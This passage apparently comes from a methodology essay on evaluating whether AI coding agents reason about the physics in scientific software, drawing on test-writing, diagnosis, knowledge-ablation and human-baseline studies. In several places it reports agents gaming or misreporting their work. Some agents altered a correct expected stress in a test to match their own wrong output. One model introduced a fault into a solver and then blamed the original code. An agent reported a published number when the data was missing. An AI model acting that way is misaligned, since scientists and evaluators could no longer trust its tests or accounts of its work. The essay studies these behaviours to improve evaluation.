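An agent's answers are good evidence of template matching only if they are 32 and then 8. If an agent gets the first question wrong, the evaluator should rewrite the instruction and run the task again before drawing any conclusion about the agent's reasoning.

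The evaluator should ask the question in a separate session with the same instruction. In the same session, it would draw the agent's attention to the exponent just before the agent needs it. But an agent may understand the rule in one session and overlook it in another, so the evaluator should repeat both parts several times and compare the rates.

A longer explanation cannot replace this check. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which hides the force law of a simulated world, scores an agent's explanation separately from its predictions. In the simple loop that Yu and colleagues used, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.539 out of 1 for its explanations on that benchmark, but its Pass@1 was 6.1%.

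## Asking the agent to test and diagnose

An agent can write a correct solver without being able to tell when a solver is wrong. Writing code, testing it and finding faults in it are separate abilities that use the physics differently, so an evaluator who asks for all three can learn more than from a pass rate alone.

A beam shows how the three can come apart. A plank is much stiffer on its edge than lying flat, so a structural program stores two numbers, Iy and Iz, for its resistance to bending about two axes. If a wall holds one end of the beam and a force F pushes on the other, the free end moves by

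δ = FL³ / (3EI)

Here L is the length and E the stiffness of the material. I is Iy if the force acts in the z direction and Iz if it acts in the y direction. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2025), in *FEM-Bench*, use this problem as one of 33 introductory tasks in structural mechanics. They also wrote a faulty program that swaps Iy and Iz. In one of their tests, Iy is 0.04 and Iz is 0.06:

| Direction of the force | Correct movement | Movement with Iy and Iz swapped |
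|---|---|---|
| z | 0.032 mm | 0.021 mm |
| y | 0.021 mm | 0.032 mm |

An agent can write the correct program by reproducing a standard set of formulas from memory. Testing the program requires the agent to choose a beam for which the mistake changes the answer, because the correct and faulty programs give the same answer for a square beam. The agent can diagnose the faulty program only by working back from two wrong movements to the swapped numbers.

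Some models could do one of these things and not another. In a single run, GPT-5 wrote two successful tests for this task but got the program itself wrong. Qwen3 Coder wrote the program correctly, but neither of its tests worked.

### Tests that catch planted faults

The usual way to grade a test is mutation testing, which runs the test on a correct program and on versions with planted faults. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), success at catching planted faults correlates with success at catching real ones. A test that rejected every program would catch every fault, so Mohammadzadeh and colleagues count a test as successful only if it also accepts the correct program.

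Hamdi and colleagues applied the same rule to their 17 harder finite element tasks, which include vibrating structures, bending plates and metals that deform permanently. Each of 15 models made five attempts at writing the program for each task and, separately, five attempts at writing tests for it. The models could not run any code. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
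|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so 87.1% and 49.9% can't be compared exactly. The rankings are easier to compare. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing programs but only average at writing tests, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranked eleventh for programs and third for tests. The three best models at writing tests all come from OpenAI, so the difference may partly reflect how much test-writing a company includes in its training.

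The results for individual tasks differ even more. When Claude Fable 5.1 had all the helper functions for a plate-bending program, it wrote the program correctly in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. On another task, which required formulas for how a triangular piece of a plate bends, all of its tests succeeded, but it got the formulas right in only two of five attempts. Across the 15 models, only four of 75 attempts produced correct formulas, yet seven models wrote successful tests every time. The formulas have to satisfy simple conditions at the corners of the triangle, and checking these conditions is much easier than deriving the formulas.

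A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a model could derive the physics itself. It is also weak evidence that the model knows what to test, because the prompt named each test and described what it should check. To measure that ability, an evaluator would have to leave out the descriptions.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0% on one version of a three-dimensional vibration task and 100% on another, although both versions concern the same function. Scores move in steps of 4 points on the first version and 6.7 on the second, which suggests that the versions required different sets of tests. In the original *FEM-Bench*, nine of the ten models, given the helper functions, correctly wrote a program to calculate the load at which a structure buckles, but no model wrote a successful test for it. The test-writing task, like any task that every model fails,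 needs an audit before its scores can be interpreted.

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at writing tests because their training data contains little test code for physics. If so, a model could understand a program well and still test it badly because it has seen few examples of such tests.

### What agents check before they submit

Agents normally run their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues gave six of the models two ways to do this. SimpleAgent can only run Python and submit an answer, while OpenHands is a general coding tool with files, a command line and, in this study, the internet. Each model again had five attempts per task. The researchers summarised the results with two measures:

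Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Here c is the number of successes in five attempts, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ estimates the chance that all three do.

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts. There are ten possible groups of three attempts. Every group contains at least one success, because only two attempts failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

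| Successes in five | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Five attempts give only a rough estimate for any one task. If the agent's true chance of success were 60% on each independent attempt, it would have a 93.6% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 21.6% chance of succeeding in all three. Averaging over 17 tasks makes the estimates less noisy.

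Pass@3 is the relevant measure when a scientist has a reliable test for correctness, because they can ask for three programs and keep one that passes. Without such a test, they have to trust whatever the agent submits, so the relevant measure is Pass³, which shows how often the agent would be correct all three times.

Running code with SimpleAgent raised Claude Opus 5's Pass@3 from 90.6% to 96.5% and its Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left its Pass³ at about 38%, so Luna solved more tasks at least occasionally without becoming more consistent.

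Many agents submitted wrong programs that had passed their own tests. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 runs in which an agent finished and submitted a program that failed the evaluation. They found six weaknesses in how the agents had checked their work, and a run could have more than one:

| Weakness | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested too few conditions | 73.1% | A vibration solver tested only on a perfect cube failed on a distorted shape |
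| Relied on general checks | 70.3% | The agent took a symmetric matrix and a correct response to rigid motion as proof that the solver was right |
| Repeated the program's error in the test | 28.5% | Both misread the same property of a metal |
| Changed the test to fit the program | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | An unchecked edit produced a negative total of permanent deformation |
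| Set too lenient a test | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The two most common weaknesses are the least informative about domain reasoning. If a wrong program passed its own tests, those tests must have missed something, and anyone who knows which case failed can see what they missed. The analysis also left out successful runs, so it does not show whether agents that wrote correct programs tested them better.

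The third and fourth weaknesses are more informative. If an agent misreads a material property and then tests against the same misreading, the test can't reveal the error. The agent that replaced a correct stress had evidence of its mistake and discarded it. An agent using the physics would have checked which of the two values was right.

Language models also sorted the runs. Three judged each run separately and agreed completely on 104 of the 249, and a fourth decided the remaining 145. The percentages are therefore approximate.

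Agents may not always write tests to check whether a program is correct. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and Sun (2026) studied 5,000 runs on ordinary software repairs and found that the agents' test files contained many more statements that print values than statements that check them. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but it catches a fault only if the agent notices that the value is wrong.

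### A separate tester

One remedy is to have a second model test the program. In a smaller experiment, Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. One model wrote the program, while the other wrote tests from the task description, without seeing the source code, and decided when to submit.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to simulate stretching a rubber-like material. Its result for a uniform stretch matched the known solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra tested the program and first found an error in another part of the calculation. It then shifted the object's entire boundary by the same amount, which should shift every interior point equally, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Claude Fable 5.1 traced this fault to an incorrect derivative and corrected it, and the program passed the final evaluation.

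This is fairly good evidence of physical reasoning, because the tester used an invariant to expose a fault that a more obvious test had missed, and the writer found the cause. But engineers routinely check rigid motion in finite element programs, so the tester may have learned this check as a template.

Pass³ was 88.8% with GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher at writing tests, so the opposite order would have been expected. However, most of the difference in Pass³ comes from a single failed attempt on one task, so the result does not show which model is the better tester.

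Both pairs did better than either model writing alone without running code (79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra). Part of that gain may come simply from running and revising the program. To isolate the effect of a separate tester, the researchers would need to run each model as a single agent with the same budget.

### Which description is wrong?

Evaluators can also leave out the writing and ask only for a diagnosis. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, built a dataset called Solver2System from 32 short equation solvers. Eight solve the heat equation, eight the wave equation, and the rest two equations for fluid flow. The model sees four accounts of the same system:

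- the solver's code
- the equation, with its starting and boundary conditions
- a description in words
- the numerical output at ten points in time

Either all four accounts agree or the researchers have corrupted exactly one. A corrupted solver might have a reversed sign or an extra term, but it still runs. The model has to say whether the accounts agree and, if not, which one is wrong.

Eight models with downloadable weights reported a disagreement in 47% of the cases where there was none. They reported one in 63% of the cases with corrupted code and 88% of those with output from a corrupted solver. On an even mix of cases with corrupted code and cases with no corruption, the models would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

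Some of the false alarms may be reasonable caution. The output came without units, grid spacing or time steps, so a model could not fully check it against the equation. When the code was the corrupted account, models wrongly blamed the output in 21% of cases. Newer Qwen models were better at identifying the corrupted account once they detected a disagreement, but they raised just as many false alarms.

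Berman and colleagues also removed the comments from the code and compared versions with the original names and with meaningless ones. With meaningless names, the models correctly identified the corrupted account 4.0 percentage points less often. The largest drop, 7.9 points, was for output from a corrupted solver, even though the renaming left that output unchanged. The models were apparently using the names in the code to work out what the other accounts should contain. As with renaming in general, the change could have removed information about the physics as well as a cue for familiar code.

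In Solver2System, the model knows that at most one account is wrong. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) sets a more open task, in which models must list every important difference between a scientific paper and its code. In one case, the paper applies two learned quantities directly, while the code first maps both to values between 0 and 1. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the 92 real differences. Models did worse on papers outside their training data, so familiarity probably helps with diagnosis as well as with writing code. Most of the real examples come from AI research, so the result may differ in physics.

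### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In a second experiment, Berman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash whether individual solvers were physically valid. Each model first judged the code by reading it. It could then take up to six actions, such as running the solver or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict.

Running the code helped most for the models that had been least accurate when they only read it. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking. Gemini 3.7 Flash with a high thinking setting was already right 93% of the time and gained 1.9 points.

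Models that correctly called a solver invalid did not always give correct reasons. The researchers checked the stated reasons in these cases against the planted fault. With extended thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every cause of the failure in 31% of them and made a false claim about the code in 21%. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real fault every time and made false claims in only 3.2% of cases at its high setting. The problem is much smaller in the newer model, at least for short programs like these.

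In one fluid solver, the change in each grid cell should equal inflow minus outflow, but the code computed outflow minus inflow. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking ran the program, got invalid numbers and correctly rejected the code. But it attributed the failure to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was the same in the correct version. A benchmark that scored only the verdict would have given the model full marks despite this wrong diagnosis.

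An agent that tends to reject everything would also score well on faulty code. When the comments came from a different solver, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. Evaluators should therefore always include correct programs and report false alarms.

Running code can mislead the stronger model as well. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted a wave solver with a spurious extra force after comparing its output with expected values, but the comparison only confirmed what the faulty program already did. In early trials, Berman and colleagues also saw a model rewrite a solver, introduce a fault and then report it as a fault in the original, so they began showing the original code again before the final answer.

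The percentages for wrong reasons rely on judgements by another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each explanation with the correct and faulty code. A human expert checked 20 of these judgements and agreed with 18 on whether the explanation had identified none, some or all of the faults. In the ten cases from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the expert found false claims in four and Gemini 3.1 Pro found them in six, so the 21% may be somewhat too high.

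The solvers are also textbook examples averaging 58 lines, so a model may have seen many correct versions of each. It could find a reversed sign by comparing the code with a version it remembers, without working out what the sign does. Diagnosis is harder in larger systems. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to diagnose failures in networks of online services and found that agents that named the right location often gave an incomplete account of how the failure spread. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) reports that current agents struggle to pinpoint the code responsible, especially when the evidence is weak.

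### Working out what code is for

Another kind of diagnosis is inferring the purpose of a program. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) collected the data and code behind 54 papers, removed titles, author names and statements of the research goals, and asked agents to infer the research questions. Claude Code matched 73.5% of the questions and Codex 70.0%, but they matched every question for only 33.3% and 24.1% of the papers, respectively.

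Alizadeh and colleagues regard this as evidence of abstract reasoning, because the same statistical method can serve many purposes. They also found little sign that the agents had recognised the papers. Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for 11.1% of them, and Codex for none.

But the agents had more information than just the code. They knew how many research questions each paper had, and they were told to read any README files. Before inferring the research questions, they also had to answer questions about the paper's main findings. One of these was about the difference in "facial expressive synchrony" between a group exposed to sexism and a control group, which almost reveals what the study was about. It would be fairer to have agents infer the research questions in a separate session, without the questions about findings.

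The same study shows why an evaluator should withhold the expected result when asking for a diagnosis. Ten of the tasks were impossible because the data was missing, and Claude Code recognised this every time. When it had the published paper, it recognised the problem only 63.3% of the time and tended to report the paper's number instead.

### Turning an explanation into a prediction

An agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it may not describe how the agent reached its answer. A model can recognise a faulty line from familiar code and then write a correct textbook justification that played no part in its choice to change the line.

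A model's code may also not match its written reasoning. *Decalage* (2026) compared the written reasoning of small coding models with the functions they produced. Under an ordinary prompt, the code contained a check in only 33.5% of cases where the reasoning mentioned one, and in 12.9% of cases where it did not, so the reasoning was related to the code but a poor guide to it. Larger models may be more consistent, though Song and colleagues found a similar gap between correct summaries and incorrect simulation files.

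An evaluator can make an explanation more useful by asking what else would be true if it were correct. Suppose an agent says that the beam program has swapped Iy and Iz. The evaluator asks the agent to predict how the program will behave on new beams, before the agent can run anything. If the diagnosis is right, the error should disappear for a square beam. With Iy at 0.04 and Iz at 0.06, the movement should be a third too small in the z direction and 50% too large in the y direction. An agent that had only noticed something odd about the line of code would have no reason to arrive at those numbers.

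The evaluator should score the diagnosis, prediction, test and repair separately. In at least some sessions, the evaluator should ask for a repair without asking for a diagnosis, since finding the fault first could make the repair easier.

An agent may recall the diagnosis of a familiar fault, so asking it to test and diagnose works best on a program whose physics the evaluator has changed. In the orbit simulator with a force of k/r^2.5, for example, an agent could write a test that total energy stays constant. If it used the usual potential energy, −k/r, a correct program would fail the test because the calculated energy would not stay constant. To write a valid test, the agent has to work out the new potential energy from the new force.

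## Comparing with solvers who lack the domain knowledge

Changing the physics or asking for a diagnosis tests domain reasoning only if a solver needs the science to get the answer right. Benchmark makers usually rely on judgement to decide this. For *AInsteinBench*, for example, experts rated the scientific depth of each task. Giving the tasks to people who don't know the science is a more direct check.

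If good programmers from outside the field can solve a task using the prompt and the surrounding code, an agent that passes could have done the same, or it could have used physics that it didn't need. Its pass is therefore not evidence for or against domain reasoning.

If programmers without the domain knowledge fail a task and experts succeed, the task probably requires something the experts know. An agent that passes could still have recalled the fix or matched a template, because unlike a human programmer, it may have read most public simulation codes. Human baselines can therefore rule out tasks that don't need the science, but they cannot show how an agent solved the rest.

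### The example of GPQA

GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, used this comparison. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. People who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

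Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is

(score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, so the gap in knowledge is wider than the raw scores suggest.

GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset, contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those non-experts' scores cannot also serve as a baseline for the subset, because their wrong answers were used to select the questions, and some of those answers will have been bad luck. An evaluator who drops every coding task that programmers solve has the same problem, and should test the remaining tasks on a second group of programmers.

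GPQA's rules would need changes for scientific code. Unrestricted web access would let people find the merged fix, and 30 minutes is too short for a repository with tens of thousands of lines.

### A design with four groups

To separate scientific knowledge from programming skill, an evaluator needs four groups:

- programmers: professional developers who have not studied the field
- domain experts: scientists in the field who write little code
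- people who are both, such as scientists who develop the field's software
- people who are neither: graduates in other subjects, after a short lesson in editing and running a program

Everyone gets the same code, description, public tests and time limit. The evaluator also has to state which references they may use. A reasonable set would be the software's manual, standard textbooks and programming documentation, with no AI, web search or later versions of the repository.

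Let P, D, B and N be the pass rates of the programmers, the domain experts, the people who are both and the people who are neither. The table shows what different results would suggest, using invented numbers:

| Type of task | P | D | B | N | B − P | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | 80% | 30% | 85% | 5% | 5 points | The code and prompt are enough for a good programmer |
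| Science and programming | 10% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 65 points | Most solvers need both kinds of skill |
| Easy edit | 15% | 70% | 75% | 10% | 60 points | The code is simple once the solver knows the science |
| Giveaway | 75% | 70% | 80% | 65% | 5 points | The description contains the answer |
| Very hard or flawed | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5 points | The task needs an audit |

B − P is the most useful gap because coding agents can already program, and the open question is whether they also need the science. D − N measures how much scientific knowledge helps people who can't program. B − D measures how much programming skill helps people who know the science, so it shows how much of an obstacle the code itself is.

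Of the tasks in earlier sections, programmers without the domain knowledge would probably pass the PySCF task in which the names of the new functions continued an existing series. They would probably fail the task about fractional electrons, because they would have no reason to expect half a pair of electrons.

The OpenMM repair could change type depending on how it is described. A programmer given the original pull request could look up the formula in a textbook, but one given only the symptom would have to find the cause first. These are guesses, and an evaluator would have to run the comparison to check them.

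B − P measures the value of scientific knowledge only if the two groups program equally well. To check this, both groups should also attempt some ordinary software tasks, where their scores should be similar. Programmers often fail for reasons unrelated to science. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks, although the tasks were mainly in their own fields of software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

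A capable programmer with access to textbooks may learn the necessary physics during the test, so the evaluator should record what each programmer reads. If one succeeds after reading two pages on the Ewald method, the task requires some science, but such a programmer can learn it quickly from the right book.

### What the existing baselines show

No published study appears to have measured how well good programmers who don't know the science repair scientific software. For each of their 12 problems, Avanesyan and colleagues scored one submission that used no domain knowledge, but a single submission doesn't show how a range of capable people would do.

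The nearest human baseline comes from biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave coding tasks to people with a technical background who knew Python but were new to biology. One task was to split a DNA sequence into overlapping pieces that a laboratory could order and join. Participants with internet access but no AI had up to five hours and averaged 0.167 out of 1.

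The task comes from *ABC-Bench*. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had already tested it on experts, 12 biologists with at least two years of Python experience. The biologists had the same time limit and averaged 0.33.

The samples are too small for the difference of 0.16 to serve as an estimate of B − P. About 15 people attempted each coding task in the novice study, including those who had AI. If half of them worked without it, one person going from 0 to 1 would move that group's average by about 0.13. The biologists' average has a standard error of 0.12. The biologists also worked from an early prompt that specified details the novices may not have had, such as the length of the overlaps.

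The experts' mistakes are more useful for designing a better study. Some were biological, such as ruling out suitable overlaps too early, while others were errors in the program's logic. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before scoring. They point out that a biologist would normally do this job with a dedicated design tool instead of a script, so the coding format may have lowered the experts' scores. They also note that researchers don't agree on who counts as an expert.

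One recommendation is to let experts use their usual tools. In a four-group study, this would assess the domain experts more fairly but give them different conditions from the other groups. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments, has its human experts direct the same AI coder as the systems do, which removes most of the differences in coding skill. In a test of domain knowledge, however, an AI coder could supply the missing science, so it would be safer to use a human programmer who follows the expert's instructions without commenting on the physics.

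A time limit can also make experts look worse than they are. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two geoscientists to set up a simulation in GEOS, a program that models underground processes. Neither had used GEOS before. The simulation, of carbon dioxide displacing salt water, required two input files.

In a one-hour session, each geoscientist finished only one file, and their set-ups scored 0.540 and 0.527 for similarity to the complete reference. One of them later worked without a time limit, finished both files in about three hours and scored 0.931. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need less than 30 minutes. The low scores in the first session therefore mostly reflect an unfamiliar tool and a short deadline, and are weak evidence of how well the participants know geoscience. Ho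 and colleagues say that the comparison is not a head-to-head ranking.

The evaluator could give everyone a practice task in the software before the timed ones and track their progress during the test. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer every 30 minutes. On most benchmarks, people without AI improved little over time, which suggests that a longer time limit would not have helped them much.

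A reasonably sized study would be expensive but feasible. It would take at most 1,600 hours if five people from each group attempted each of 20 tasks, with up to four hours per attempt. The baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took 2,529 hours, and those in *ABC-Bench* took 175 hours. The 1,600 hours would cost $80,000 at the $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their coding participants, though experts in a narrow field might ask for more.

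### Removing the science from the prompt

A knowledge ablation removes scientific information from the prompt, and it is cheaper because it needs no human solvers. Xu and colleagues ran one on the 91 SWE-bench Science tasks where they could separate auxiliary material, such as equations and diagnoses, from the definitions each task needs. They used the same code and tests with and without the auxiliary material.

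| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 without the information | 36.26% | 16.48% |
| Pass@1 with the information | 31.87% | 23.08% |
| Tasks solved in both versions | 21 | 12 |
| Solved only without the information | 12 | 3 |
| Solved only with the information | 8 | 9 |
| Solved in neither | 50 | 67 |

The information appears to have helped the weaker agent and slightly harmed the stronger one, although Xu and colleagues do not claim that either change is statistically significant. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the hidden tests rose from 73.23% to 74.06%, so its patches did not get worse overall.

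Xu and colleagues inspected GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the information could supply constraints that were not apparent from the code, such as how the program should behave in limiting cases. It could also lead the agent to accept a supplied explanation too early or change more of the program than necessary.

It is tempting to conclude that an agent that does no better with the information doesn't use the science. But there are several other explanations for a null effect:

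- The agent already knows the science.
- The task doesn't need the science, so the information is irrelevant.
- The definitions and code in both versions already contain what the agent needs.
- The information helps on some tasks and misleads the agent on others, so the effects cancel out.
- Something else, such as a difficult change across many files, is preventing the agent from solving the task.

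GPT-5.6 Sol's results provide direct evidence of cancellation. Its net change was only four tasks, but 20 tasks had different outcomes in the two versions. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which an evaluator could measure by running each version several times.

Human programmers could help with the other explanations if they attempted the same two versions:

| Effect on programmers | Effect on the agent | Likely explanation |
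|---|---|---|
| Large gain | No gain | The agent already has the knowledge, or can't use it in this form |
| Large gain | Large gain | The agent lacked the knowledge but can use it |
| No gain, high pass rate | No gain, high pass rate | The task doesn't need the information |
| No gain, low pass rate | No gain, low pass rate | The obstacle lies elsewhere, or the information isn't useful |

When only the programmers gain, the agent's pass rate without the information helps decide between the two explanations. If that rate is high, the agent probably already has the knowledge. The knowledge could still be a template, so the evaluator would need to change the physics to learn more.

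*SciPredict* (2026) ran a similar comparison on people, but with questions about the outcomes of experiments instead of coding tasks. Experts answered each question, received background information and then answered it again. A better second answer could come from the background information or from more time to think. Randomly assigning each expert to answer a question either with or without the background information would avoid this problem.

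### SciCode with and without background

Tian and colleagues built a knowledge ablation into SciCode, their benchmark of scientific programming. Each step can be given with or without background written by a scientist, which explains the relevant theory and often gives the equations. A model that receives the background is tested mainly on coding and following instructions, while a model that doesn't must also supply the science.

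In 2024, the best model solved 4.6% of the whole problems without the background, and the best result with the background was 12.3%. Tian and colleagues concluded that the models lacked scientific knowledge and reasoning ability. But the original prompts often left out conventions that the tests required, and the background may have supplied some of them. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from clearer instructions.

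Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison after correcting the benchmark. The table shows five models' scores without the background and how far each score fell when it was removed:

| Model | Steps passed without background | Drop | Whole problems solved without background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 12.5 points | 65.6% | 25.0 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 16.7 points | 51.6% | 35.9 points |
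| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 10.4 points | 57.8% | 20.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 22.1 points | 46.4% | 31.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 20.9 points | 40.6% | 28.2 points |

The background clearly helps all five models, but GPT-5.5 still completed more than four-fifths of the steps without it. This result is as ambiguous as a null effect would be, because the model may have known the science for those steps, or the steps may have needed only ordinary programming.

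Hu and colleagues also looked at 31 steps that at least two of the three leading models failed without the background and passed with it. They found four recurring causes of failure, not all of which were missing facts.

In one problem, light holds a row of tiny particles in place and also makes them act on each other. The frequency at which a particle of mass m vibrates is

Ω = √((k + K) / m)

where k is the stiffness of the light trap and K is the total stiffness from the other particles. Claude Opus 4.8 left out k, GPT-5.5 left out the shift due to K, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled k. If k is 3, K is 1 and m is 1, the correct frequency is 2, while these mistakes would give 1, 1.73 and 2.65. The models seem to have known roughly what the calculation involved but could not put it together reliably.

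In the finite element problem, by contrast, all three models fell back on the same textbook method. The prompt already contained the correct equations, so the background helped by repeating them where the models needed them. A shared textbook answer is better evidence of template matching than three different mistakes in a derivation.

The other causes were a wrong fact and small coding errors. When light bounces straight back off a material, its momentum changes from k to −k, so it transfers 2k. The models used k. Hu and colleagues classify this as a specialised fact, but a model could have derived it from the reversal in direction. In a simulation of molecules at a fixed temperature, the models chose the right method but made slips such as halving a time step twice. The models could check their code against the background, so even a large improvement doesn't prove that a model lacked the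 science.

### Human experts also rely on familiar patterns

The renaming tests don't settle whether a solver that does worse after a surface change lacks understanding. Research on human expertise helps with that question.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or ramps, and the PhD students by the principle needed for the solution, such as conservation of energy. This supports the common view that experts look beyond a problem's surface features.

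An evaluator could ask an agent to sort faulty programs in the same way. Suppose a heat solver and a fluid solver both fail to conserve a quantity, while a second heat solver breaks a symmetry. An agent sorting by subject would group the two heat solvers, while one sorting by principle would group the two programs with conservation failures. But textbooks also classify problems by principle, so a model could produce the expert grouping without being able to repair any of the programs.

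In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) found that experts also depend on familiar patterns. They asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing line in short programs. Some programs followed the usual conventions, while others broke them, for example by using a variable called `MAX` to hold a minimum. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the conventional programs, but lost most of that advantage on the unconventional ones, where their expectations about code misled them.

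*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* compares people and models more directly. In the human study it uses, 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short functions. The table shows accuracy by self-reported experience, along with the two best of the seven models tested:

| Solver | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
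| Intermediate programmers | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced group | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The most experienced students did better with misleading names, but none of the models showed this pattern. The paper suggests that these students relied on the structure of the code instead of the names.

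That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The most experienced group did worse than the intermediate group on the original code, so the labels may not reflect skill very well. The most experienced group's percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones, so a few answers could account for much of the rise. The models are also small and old, so their results may not apply to current coding agents.

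The studies report different responses to misleading code among experts, but neither shows that a drop in performance proves a solver lacks understanding. Names and conventions are usually reliable, so a knowledgeable solver has good reason to use them.

Evaluators could give the altered tasks to people who know both the science and programming. If renaming lowers an agent's pass rate from 60% to 45% and the experts' from 80% to 65%, it has probably made the tasks harder for everyone. A much larger drop for the agent would suggest that it relies more on familiar names than experts do.

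The same comparison would be useful when the physics changes. In the orbit task, even physicists may sometimes use Kepler's law from habit and answer 8. If they answer 8 in 15% of attempts, an agent that does so in 20% is behaving much like them, while one that does so in 70% is probably reproducing the familiar formula.

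## Working out what the differences support

Each of these comparisons produces two pass rates, whether the change renames the code, alters the physics or removes scientific information. The difference between the rates may be due to the change or to luck. To judge which is more likely, an evaluator needs to know how many tasks passed only in the original version and how many passed only in the changed one.

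### Counting the tasks that changed

In the knowledge ablation by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 of the 91 tasks only with the scientific information and 12 only without it. The other 71 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't indicate whether the information helped or hurt.

If the information made no difference, each of the 20 changed tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test works out how often 20 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8. For n changed tasks, with k in the less common direction, this probability is

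p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

where C counts combinations, as in the formula for Pass@3. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is about 0.50, so fair coins would split this unevenly about half the time. DeepSeek-V4-flash's changed tasks split 9 to 3 in favour of the information:

p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 = 0.146

By convention, researchers look for a p below 0.05, so neither result shows an effect. To reach that threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 changed tasks would have needed to split at least 15 to 5, and DeepSeek-V4-flash's 12 at least 10 to 2. With five or fewer changed tasks, p cannot fall below 0.05, even if all of them go the same way.

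The exact test is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. The mid-p version lowers the two p-values to 0.38 and 0.09, which doesn't change the conclusion. An evaluator should choose between the versions before seeing the results.

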